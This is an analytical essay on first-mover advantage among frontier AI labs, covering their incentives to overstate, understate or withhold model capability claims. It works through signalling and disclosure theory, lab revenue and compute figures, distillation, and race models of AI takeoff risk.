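# First-mover advantage in frontier AI, and whether it leads labs to overstate or understate their models

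## Who hears a lab's claims, and what counts as overstating or understating

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable general AI models. American labs include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each wants to be ahead, partly in the hope of a first-mover advantage, which is a lasting gain from arriving before its rivals, beyond the gain from having the better product. A lab's lead is the time a rival needs to match its current best model.

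Outsiders learn how the labs' models compare largely from the labs themselves. Suppose a lab finishes training a model and its own tests show that it is clearly stronger than anything on the market. The lab could report this, claim more or less than the tests support, or keep quiet. Its choice affects what customers buy, what investors pay for shares, how hard rivals work, and which rules regulators apply.

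### Announcement, release and misreporting

An announcement tells the public about a model, a release lets outsiders use it, and internal deployment means the company uses it itself, for instance to write code for the next model. These steps can be months apart. In 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol as its strongest model yet but gave it a restricted release, in which only a small group of trusted partners could use it. OpenAI described this as a short-term government access process. Unlike an announcement, a full release exposes the lab to distillation, in which a follower trains its own model on the stronger model's outputs and so copies part of its ability.

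A lab overstates a model when it reports more strength than its own evidence supports, and understates it when it reports less. Withholding means reporting nothing. Because the standard is the evidence the lab holds, a lab that honestly reports a result that later tests overturn has made a mistake but has not overstated.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in early 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a human expert about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A lab with a result this imprecise could stress the low end or the high end without writing a false sentence.

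Outsiders often cannot tell whether a lab is overstating, understating or accurately reporting its models' abilities. In the filing that US law requires before a share sale, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" a capability threshold in its own safety policy. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a lab's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards, and this one concerns AI dramatically accelerating AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) interprets the public evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. If Anthropic's private evidence pointed the same way, the filing was an understatement. But Cotra had not seen that evidence, and deciding whether the threshold has been met requires a judgment about what caused the acceleration.

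METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave the public little evidence because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred, so readers at least knew that evidence was missing.

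### The audiences

Rivals can respond to news of progress by speeding up (pursuit) or by giving up that contest (deterrence). Regulators may apply capability thresholds or compute thresholds. A compute threshold is the number of computing operations used in training above which a rule applies. The table lists possible motives for misreporting to each audience, but not how strong each motive is.

| Audience | Why sounding stronger could pay | Why sounding weaker, or silence, could pay |
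| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers | They may sign contracts before they have tried the model | They may stop buying the current model while they wait for the next |
| Investors | They may put a higher value on the company | They may sue over claims that turn out false |
| Recruits | Researchers may prefer to work on the strongest models | Those who fear the technology may stay away |
| Rivals | They may abandon a contest they expect to lose | They may speed up, or copy an approach they now know works |
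| Regulators | They may give the lab a larger say in new rules | They may leave the model outside stricter rules |
| The public | Attention brings users | Alarm may bring pressure for restrictions |

A lab can rarely address only one of the audiences in the table. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published internal measurements to promote shared safety standards, and conceded that they give "competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Competitors also hear warnings about danger. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The people who had to patch that software needed to know, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, takes this remark as a sign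 that a competitor can read a safety warning as an advertisement for a technical advance.

### Cheap talk, proof and costly signals

How much a listener should believe depends on what stops the speaker from lying. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two extremes in the economic literature, one where speakers can hide information but cannot lie, and another where they can tell any lie without a direct penalty.

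The second extreme is cheap talk, a statement that requires no sacrifice to make and that nobody can check when it is made. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) opened with "Our smartest, fastest, most useful model yet". Users could try GPT-5, but they could not confirm a claim like "most useful" by doing so, because the phrase does not specify a use.

Cheap talk can still carry some information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender and a receiver who acts on the message, and shows that the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in. For example, suppose scores are equally likely anywhere from 0 to 100, and every lab wants listeners to believe a number 10 points above its true score. Exact figures are then useless, because labs would add 10, listeners would learn to subtract 10, and labs would add more. But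 labs can still credibly make two coarse claims, "below 30" and "above 30", which listeners read as 15 and 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A lab at 20 wants to pass for 30, which is nearer to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully claims the lower range. A lab at 40 wants to pass for 50, which is nearer to 65, so it truthfully claims the higher one. If labs want to add 25 points or more, listeners learn nothing from their claims.

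Cheap talk gets vaguer as the interests of speaker and listener diverge. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, it can reveal everything when their interests are shared and reveals nothing when their interests are directly opposed. A lab that wants to look as strong as possible to customers, whatever the truth, is close to the case of opposed interests.

Verifiable disclosure comes with evidence that others can check, so the speaker can stay silent but cannot lie. Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman both analysed it in 1981. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman imagined a seller who may label a box of apples "at least six apples" but may not label it falsely. Buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven. They conclude by the same reasoning that an unlabelled box holds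 none.

When several sellers can prove their quality, they disclose it one after another, starting with the best, in a process economists call unravelling. For example, three labs might have provable scores of 50, 70 and 90. Buyers know the scores but not which lab has which, so they value each silent lab at the average of all the silent ones, which is 70 at first. The 90 lab gains by proving its score, so it does. The average of the remaining two is then 60, so the 70 lab gains by proving its score too. Buyers can now infer that the last lab scored 50, so they know every score even though no lab lied or was legally required to disclose. Grossman argued that the result holds even for a single seller with no competitors, and he thought a fast innovator with a new product was especially likely to be in that position.

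The assumptions do a lot of work. Proof must cost nothing, buyers must know that the seller has the evidence, and they must draw the right conclusion from silence. There must also be a single audience, one that always pays more for a higher score. Relaxing these one at a time changes the numbers:

- If proof costs a lab the equivalent of 15 points, the 90 lab still pays for it, but the 70 lab would spend 15 to gain 10. It stays silent, and silence remains worth 60.
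- If buyers think it equally likely that a lab has no conclusive test result at all, silence may be innocent. The 70 and 90 labs prove their scores when they can, but silence stays worth 65, and a lab that knows it scored 50 can hide among those with nothing to show. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken work out the general case in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, where some information always stays hidden.
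- If a rival is also listening, and proof of a 90 would provoke a response that costs the lab 45 points, the 90 lab keeps quiet whatever silence is worth. The silent labs then average 70 again.

In the last case, a lab's silence is no longer a sign that it is weak. Something similar happens outside AI, though for a different reason. Bond and Zeng (2018) cite a study of restaurant hygiene ratings in which the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their ratings, while relatively good ones did so to distinguish themselves from worse ones.

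A costly signal is an act that people believe because it would be too expensive for someone without the claimed quality. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) uses education as its example. Employers value less productive workers at 1 and more productive workers at 2, and a unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers would net 0.5 by studying, so they take the wage of 1 instead, while more productive workers study because they net 1.25. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the groups, even if education teaches nothing.

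An expensive signal helps buyers identify a strong model only if it costs more for a lab with a weak one. A launch event is a poor signal because a rich lab with a weak model can pay for one just as easily. A promise to refund customers when the model fails at a stated task is a better signal because it costs a lab more the more often its model fails. Grossman made the same argument about warranties against breakdown.

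Most of what labs publish falls between these pure types, and a statement can change type over time. A test score for an unreleased model is close to cheap talk until outsiders get access to the model. Even then, checking is slow. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one of its evaluations takes at least one to two weeks.

### Measures of strength

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the result is usually the share of tasks a model gets right. Benchmarks are easy to quote, and labs can tune models to them. They also stop being informative once the best models solve nearly all the tasks.

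A time horizon measures a model's ability by how long tasks take humans. METR gives models software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, estimates how long each takes a skilled human, and fits a curve for the model's chance of success as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The figure does not mean that GPT-5 could do any two-hour job or work unattended for that long.

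The trend in time horizons is more robust than any single value. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so equal multiples don't represent equal progress. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but its paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still warns that measurement is becoming more difficult.

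Composite indices, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, combine results from many benchmarks into one number. This reduces the effect of any single outlier, but it hides where a model is strong or weak.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first round of training, so lower is better. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that word after the first three, and the pretraining loss is the average over every word or word fragment in the test text. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and a model at about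 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next fragment. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, note that the figures cover 13 models and a fixed body of OpenAI's own code, and that since early 2026 the loss has fallen about seven times faster than before.

A model can look strong on one of these measures and ordinary on another because they capture different things. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, in OpenAI's data, GPT-5.2 has only slightly better pretraining loss than GPT-4, which is almost three years older. Nobody who used both would consider them equally capable. Most of the improvement came from post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and reason at length,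 which pretraining loss doesn't measure. A change in how OpenAI's models split text into fragments may also blur the comparison, and similar differences make it hard to compare labs. Ivanov (2026) found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that models anyone can download also improved in ways pretraining loss misses. At equal pretraining loss, their scores on the Epoch index still rose about half as fast as scores at the open-weight frontier.

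The kind of task matters as much. Models do best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, because developers can train them on such tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from the Epoch index with those that OpenAI and Google report from work inside their companies, at an 80% success rate. The inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Real projects are messier than benchmark tasks, so the gap does not make either number false, but a lab that quoted only the inferred horizon would leave a very different impression from one that quoted only its internal figure.

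## How much being first is worth to a frontier lab

The more a lab gains from being ahead, the more reason it has to misrepresent its models. In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery traced a firm's gains from moving first to three sources. A pioneer may keep a technological lead because it learns from experience or guards its inventions. It may take scarce resources, such as good suppliers, before rivals can get them. And its customers may stay because changing sellers takes money or effort. The paper also describes advantages in coming later, since imitating usually costs less than inventing and a follower can see what customers want before spending anything.

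The evidence that pioneers win is weaker than it looks. Suppose ten firms each pioneer a different market, six fail, and the other four each end up with 30% of their market. A survey of the surviving firms would show an average share of 30%, but the average over all ten is 12%. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis argued in *Pioneer Advantage* (1993) that earlier studies had overstated pioneers' success by leaving out those that failed. They used historical records to study 50 product categories and found that almost half of the pioneers had failed. Firms that led a market early in its growth did much better, though they had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

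OpenAI arguably belongs in the second group. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and in 2021 Google showed a conversational model called LaMDA. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and became the early leader in a market that Google had done much to make possible.

### Customers

Consumers seem to stick with what they know. In evidence at its US antitrust trial in April 2025, Google estimated that ChatGPT had about 600 million monthly users and that its own Gemini had 350 million. By then ChatGPT had faced capable free competitors for about two years, including one from Google, which runs Android and the dominant search engine. Both products have grown substantially since.

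Businesses have been less loyal. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, so the exact shares deserve some suspicion. But the direction fits Anthropic's share prospectus (S-1). According to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese summary of the filing, Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Investors valued the company at $183 billion in December 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and at $965 billion by the end of May 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) notes that this was more than OpenAI's valuation for the first time.

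Part of the explanation is that the market was tiny when OpenAI was first in it. If annual spending grows a hundredfold after 2023, even a pioneer that won every customer that year had sales equal to only 1% of the later market.

Business customers can also switch labs. Most of them reach a model through an API, which lets their own software send it requests, and the labs' APIs work in similar ways. Moving to another lab can take only small changes to the code, although the customer must then retest whatever it had tuned to the old model. Contracts do little to stop customers from leaving. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage. Much of the company's revenue comes under contracts that let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.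 At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue for services it had yet to deliver, less than its revenue for the second quarter alone. It has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year deals with fixed minimum spending, which it would have less need to do if customers found it hard to leave.

One figure in the prospectus, net revenue retention of about 900% as given by Huxiu, seems to point the other way. This measure usually compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same customers spent a year earlier. Growth in some accounts can hide departures in others. If 100 customers each spent $1 last year, 40 of them left, and the other 60 now spend $15 each, retention is 900%. Still, if Anthropic's figure covers all customers, nearly two-thirds of first-half revenue came from customers who were already there a year before, which shows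 real persistence. But many of these customers probably thought Claude was the best model for their work throughout, in which case they stayed for the product and Anthropic's early arrival had little to do with it.

A better test is what happens when a lab's models fall behind. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but only by 47% from the second to the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, connects the slowdown to a period when the practical quality of Anthropic's models slipped relative to others. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Mowshowitz also mentions problems with how long Anthropic keeps data from customers who use its Fable model, and claims that usage dips in the summer, so model quality may explain only some of the slowdown. Revenue still rose by more than $5 billion in the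 third quarter. Customers seem to have quickly taken new spending elsewhere, but moved what they already spent slowly, if at all.

Usage data should be another advantage, since a lab with more users sees more of what people ask and where its models fail. I know of no good public estimate of how much this helps. It may help less than it does in web search, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic do not, by default, train on what business customers send through their APIs, so some of the most demanding users contribute the least training data.

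### The value of a four-month lead

A hypothetical example shows why retention matters. Suppose a lab earns an extra $1 billion a month while it has the best model, and a rival catches up after four months. If all the extra customers then leave, the lead was worth $4 billion. If half of the extra revenue continues for another 24 months, the lab earns $12 billion more, bringing the value of the lead to $16 billion. Without retention, the lab would have to stay ahead for 16 months to earn that much.

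Customers are more likely to leave gradually than all at once. If the extra revenue shrinks by 20% a month once the rival has caught up, it adds up to $4 billion from then on. If it shrinks by 3% a month, the total is about $32 billion, ignoring interest. So a lab should care a lot about being first, even by a few weeks, if it expects to keep its customers. If it expects them to switch to whichever model is best, it should care more about being ahead most of the time.

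The sum also leaves out the rival's next model. If the rival overtakes the leader instead of just catching up, the leader will lose some of the persistent revenue too. The third quarter suggests that the outcome for business customers falls somewhere between the two cases.

### Chips, capital and people

Scarce computing power gives labs a more traditional reason to hurry. Data centres take years to build, so a lab that reserves capacity early may leave less for others. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) argued in June that whichever company went public first would gain an immediate advantage in securing chips, data centres and talent. Anthropic went first, and announced on November 20 that its offering had closed, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

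Anthropic has used its access to money to reserve computing capacity. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that an amended version of the prospectus put the company's computing commitments at $895.4 billion. A lab that hasn't reserved enough can lose money by buying more at short notice. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, but $5 billion of short-term computing power turned this into a $567 million loss in the third.

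But reserving capacity doesn't shut out rivals who own it. Anthropic's suppliers include Google and SpaceXAI, which both build competing models. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report in The Register that makes this point about Anthropic's dependence on its competitors. These suppliers can sell Anthropic a great deal of capacity and still decide how much to keep for themselves.

Commitments on this scale are also risky for the company that makes them. Kahn points out that Anthropic owes much of the money no matter how little its customers use, and that those customers can leave. The company told investors in the prospectus that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its obligations. If a rival takes the lead for a year, Anthropic will still be paying for capacity it reserved expecting to stay near the front. This gives it another reason to stay near the front and to persuade customers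 that it has.

Talent is harder to keep. Researchers may prefer the lab with the best model and the most chips, but California, where most of the American labs are, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. New hires can't legally bring a former employer's code, but they can bring a good sense of which ideas worked and which didn't.

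### What shortens a lead

Followers also learn from the leader without hiring anyone. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, the first prominent model trained to reason at length before answering. It hid the model's raw reasoning and published little about the training. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which scored similarly on many mathematics and coding benchmarks, along with a paper explaining how to train it. OpenAI had already shown other labs that the approach worked.

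The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Both estimates compare released models on benchmarks, so they exclude any lead a lab holds in unreleased models, and they may understate the lag of followers that tune their models to benchmarks. Even so, the four-month lead in the example above is about the right size.

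Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is one way for a lab to catch up. When those outputs include reasoning, the lab gets worked solutions that its model would otherwise have to discover by trial and error. In the R1 paper, DeepSeek compared two ways of improving the same mid-sized model. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers, brought its score on a set of competition mathematics problems to 47%. Training it on R1's outputs brought the score to almost 73%.

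A follower can copy only so much this way. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters initially liked the results, but the models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's confident style and had not improved on tasks the training examples did not cover. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a stronger base model would help more than further imitation. DeepSeek's later result shows how much a follower can gain when its base model is good and the outputs it learns from contain useful reasoning.

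Labs treat distillation as a serious threat. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It also said that when it released a new model during this period, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic has an interest in blaming its rivals' progress on copying, and the number of exchanges does not measure how much they improved the rivals' models. If the account is right, rivals can start using a new model to narrow the leader's lead within a day of its release.

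### Research speed as the prize

The benefits of being first described so far are fairly modest, because leads last months, business customers can leave, and followers copy the leader. But many people in the industry now think the main benefit is faster AI research. A better model writes code, runs experiments and suggests ideas for its successor, so the lab that has it first also has better help building the next one.

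Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* lays out the company's version of this argument. In the final stage, which it calls "closing the loop," AI agents build and train new models themselves, and future versions of Claude continuously improve Claude. Anthropic writes that this has not happened and is not inevitable. It reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but that does not mean they do research eight times as fast.

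Mowshowitz, who went through the prospectus in detail, thinks Anthropic's core business plan is to close the loop on self-improvement. On this reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't close the loop. The company also warned that it might notice a large acceleration only afterwards. *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes this warning, along with another that flaws in current models could spread to the models they help build.

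Anthropic's spending is consistent with this plan. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. These figures are hard to reconcile with Huxiu's, which put total spending on computing and infrastructure at 48% of revenue, or about $7.8 billion. Even if the lower total is right, more than two-thirds of it went to something other than serving customers. This doesn't prove that Anthropic values research speed for its own sake, because a company that only wanted to sell better models next year would also spend heavily on research.

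Gruber (2026) argues in *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* that buying the shares makes sense only for someone who believes that Anthropic alone is about to win a race to superintelligence. That seems too strong. Fortune reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May, so the $965 billion valuation was about 20 times revenue. That is high, but investors could justify it by expecting several more years of fast growth in a market with two or three large companies.

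Faster research also does not, by itself, make a lead permanent. If a follower goes through the same stages as the leader four months later, then when the leader's model speeds up its research, the follower gets the same boost four months after that, and the lead is still four months. But the leader now makes more progress in those months. If it was improving by 1 point a month and now improves by 4, the same lead is worth 16 points instead of 4. To lengthen its lead, the leader needs something that the follower will not have four months later, such as more chips or a model that it keeps from being copied.

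If progress gets fast enough, a lab may need only a constant lead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a "takeoff period" that starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, with the last half of the progress taking about three months. A lab three months behind on the same path would be about halfway when the leader finished.

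### What the race models assume

Gan's model also shows most explicitly how such a prize changes behaviour. Three labs each choose how much of their computing power to put into research on stronger models. The model counts only the value that remains at the end of the takeoff, not revenue from customers along the way, and Gan assumes that the labs compete for half of that value through their arrival dates. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds but guarantees nothing. With Gan's numbers, a lab that arrives four months ahead of two tied rivals can expect about 40% of the contested half, compared with 33% in a three-way tie.

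That modest edge is enough to produce a race. Arriving one month sooner is worth about 2.75% of a lab's stake, with 0.25% coming from impatience and 2.5% from a better chance at the prize. The lab weighs this gain against the added danger of going faster. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all three, but each lab counts only the third of the loss that it would bear itself. It will therefore wait a month only if waiting reduces the cumulative hazard by three times 2.75%, or about 0.083. Without a prize for arriving first, a reduction of 0.0075 would be enough. At full speed the cumulative hazard is about 1.39, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe.

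The labs in the model finish the takeoff in 18 months. If a rule set the same research share for all of them, at the level that maximises their joint payoff, the takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. Removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90% of the gap between these two outcomes if it is removed first. The order matters because each lab's neglect of the danger to others magnifies every reason to hurry. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

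Gan's model shows how much racing labs would have to care about arriving first to put half of their computing power into research. The results are not evidence that the real prize is large, because Gan assumed that behaviour and chose the strength of the contest to produce it. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. For takeoff periods shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest in the model leads labs to put half of their computing power into research.

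In the model, if every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Real open-weight releases come late and leave a lot out, so they would have a weaker effect. Restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Anthropic tells investors on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance their financial interests against its public benefit purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic does not intend to slow the frontier on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry.

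*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about competition using a different model, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, the industry shifts resources towards speed. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing to build AGI (AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks) even though reaching it has a negative expected value.

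An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A firm gains 100 if it wins and there is no catastrophe, and loses 150 if there is one, whether or not it took part in the race. With five firms racing, the chance of catastrophe is 50%, so even a firm certain to win would expect to lose 25. A firm with a one-in-five chance of winning expects to lose 65. If it drops out, the other four still race, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 48%, and the firm expects to lose 72, so it does better by racing. The model assumes that firms see enormous value in being first (UChicago Harris, 2026), so it can't be used to test whether they are right.

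The two models end at arrival. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms deploy AI whose safety is uncertain, and find that competition can make them deploy earlier or later. A first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy too early, which is more likely the more similar their technologies are. But a firm may also wait too long, because it can learn from what happens to a rival that goes first. Learning from a rival is one of the latecomer's advantages that Lieberman and Montgomery described in 1988. It applies more to releasing a model to customers than to using it for research, since a lab can leave the risks of a public release to its rivals while it uses its own new model to build the next one.

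## Why a strong announcement can pay before anyone can check it

Customers, investors and recruits often have to choose between labs before they can try the model that would settle the choice. A lab can influence them by announcing the model early. It can also make the model sound stronger, or closer to release, than it is, and benefit until someone discovers the exaggeration.

Economists first studied this in the computer industry. The US government accused IBM of gaining market power by announcing new computers while they were still early in development, and in the 1990s critics accused Microsoft of something similar. Levy's *Vaporware* (1996) quotes the Justice Department's standard, under which such an announcement breaks antitrust law only if it is "knowingly false" and helps the firm gain, keep or use market power. By then the industry used the word "vaporware" for software that was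 long past its promised release date.

### Buyers who wait

Farrell and Saloner's *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986) studies goods that become more useful as more people use compatible ones, such as operating systems. Everyone who buys the old product before a new one arrives makes the old one harder to displace, so the date of an announcement can decide which product wins. Suppose the old product has 50 users and gains 10 a month. A new, incompatible product will arrive in four months and will win only if the old one has fewer than 75 users by then. Without an announcement, the old product reaches 90 users and survives. If an announcement persuades half of the new buyers to wait, it reaches only 70 and loses.

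Announcements in this theory are truthful, but they can still do harm. Buyers who wait for the new product may be better off, but existing users of the old product lose out, as do later buyers who would have preferred the old one. There is some evidence that announcements make people wait. *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2005) cites a study by Dranove and Gandal, which found that the announcement of DIVX, a rival disc format, slowed the adoption of DVDs.

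The effect is probably weaker for AI models, because one company's use of Claude does little to make Claude more useful to another, although shared tools and integrations create some benefit. Buyers may still wait if a purchase ties them down. In the model by Choi and colleagues, a customer who buys today's product cannot switch when the new one arrives, and therefore waits if the expected improvement outweighs the loss from going without until then. A bank about to sign a two-year contract with a fixed minimum spend is in roughly this position, but a company that pays by usage can use the current model today and switch later. Since so much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who can leave at short notice, early announcements probably delay few purchases other than large multi-year contracts.

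An announcement may lead the lab's own customers to wait, as well as its rivals' customers. *Vaporware* (Bao, 2008) finds that a misleading announcement can benefit a firm only if its market share is sufficiently low. Suppose an announcement delays $100 million of purchases, spread across the market in proportion to each lab's sales. A lab with 10% of the market delays $10 million of its own sales and $90 million of its rivals'. A lab with 60% delays $60 million of its own sales and $40 million of its rivals'. A challenger therefore has more reason than a market leader to announce early.

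### Rivals who hesitate

An announcement can also discourage competitors. In *Truth or Consequences* (2001), Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao modelled firms that deliberately announce products they will deliver late, to dissuade others from developing competing ones. They then compared announced and actual release dates in the software industry and found patterns consistent with some firms doing this. This evidence of intent is indirect, since software also runs late when its developers are honest but too optimistic.

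A false announcement deters a rival only if enough announcements are true. Suppose a rival would earn $50 million from a competing product if the announced product never appears, and lose $30 million if it does. The rival stays out if it thinks the announcement has more than a 62.5% chance of being true. If 70% of such announcements are true, the false 30% deter it as well as the true ones do. *Vaporware as a Means of Entry Deterrence* (Haan, 2003) shows that the possibility of lying can hurt consumers even when the firm has a new product.

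A strong model announcement from Google will not make OpenAI leave the market. At most, a lab can expect such an announcement to make a rival drop or delay a particular product. Taking attention away from a rival is easier. Constellation Research's *The private preview plague* (2026) describes technology vendors trying to make news during a competitor's main conference, often with products that most customers will not get for months. New models can also take attention from each other without any bluffing. S&P Global (2026) describes a run of launches in late 2025 that began with Google's Gemini 3. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 followed and regained the lead on some coding benchmarks, and then OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made further gains on reasoning. A lab could also draw attention away from a rival's launch by announcing a test score before it has a finished product.

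### When overstating pays

Overstating a model pays if the gain exceeds the chance of exposure times the loss from exposure. Suppose an inflated claim wins a lab $200 million, and exposure would cost it $300 million in cancelled orders, disappointed users and distrust at its next launch. The lab breaks even if the chance of exposure is two in three. At 60%, the expected loss is $180 million, so the lab comes out $20 million ahead on average, while at 80% it ends up $40 million behind.

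Quick outside testing makes exposure more likely and leaves less time for the claim to bring in money. If the $200 million would arrive evenly over ten weeks and independent results appear after two, the claim brings in only $40 million. Overstating then loses money unless the chance of exposure is below about 13%. METR needs at least a week or two for one of its evaluations, so a lab that gives testers no access before launch has about that long before METR's results can contradict its claims.

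A lab may lose little if its overstatement is exposed late. Labs replace their models every few months, and few customers will care in November that a lab oversold a model it retired in August. If exposure costs the lab only $100 million by then, overstating is worth $120 million on average, even when exposure is 80% likely.

Labs are most tempted to inflate claims that are specific enough to influence a decision but slow to check, such as a model's training cost or its results on the lab's private tests. Listeners ignore praise that is too vague to check, and they quickly catch a false public benchmark score for a released model.

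A lab's incentive to overstate also depends on how much of the gain it keeps after the overstatement is exposed. A customer who pays by usage can leave within days if the model disappoints. An investor who has bought shares in a private company generally can't get the money back without suing, and a researcher who has changed jobs will probably stay for a while. So labs have more reason to overstate to investors and recruits than to customers, although an investor considering billions can demand evidence first.

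Economists have often argued that reputation keeps firms honest. Levy describes a firm that succeeds with vaporware as exploiting its reputation for truthful announcements, which it can do only while customers still believe it. In Levy's model, firms that can deliver early tell the truth, while those that will deliver later are tempted to lie.

Choi and colleagues reach a related result in a model of a firm that launches two products in succession. The firm cares about its reputation only because of the second launch, and it cares more when that product is more likely to be good. As a simplified example, suppose a lie about today's weak model earns $50 million, and a good reputation will be worth $100 million if the next model is strong and nothing if it is weak. A lab with a 70% chance of a strong next model would lose $70 million on average by lying, so it tells the truth. A lab with a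 30% chance would lose only $30 million on average, so it lies. Customers can't tell the two labs apart, so they discount every strong claim but still learn something from it.

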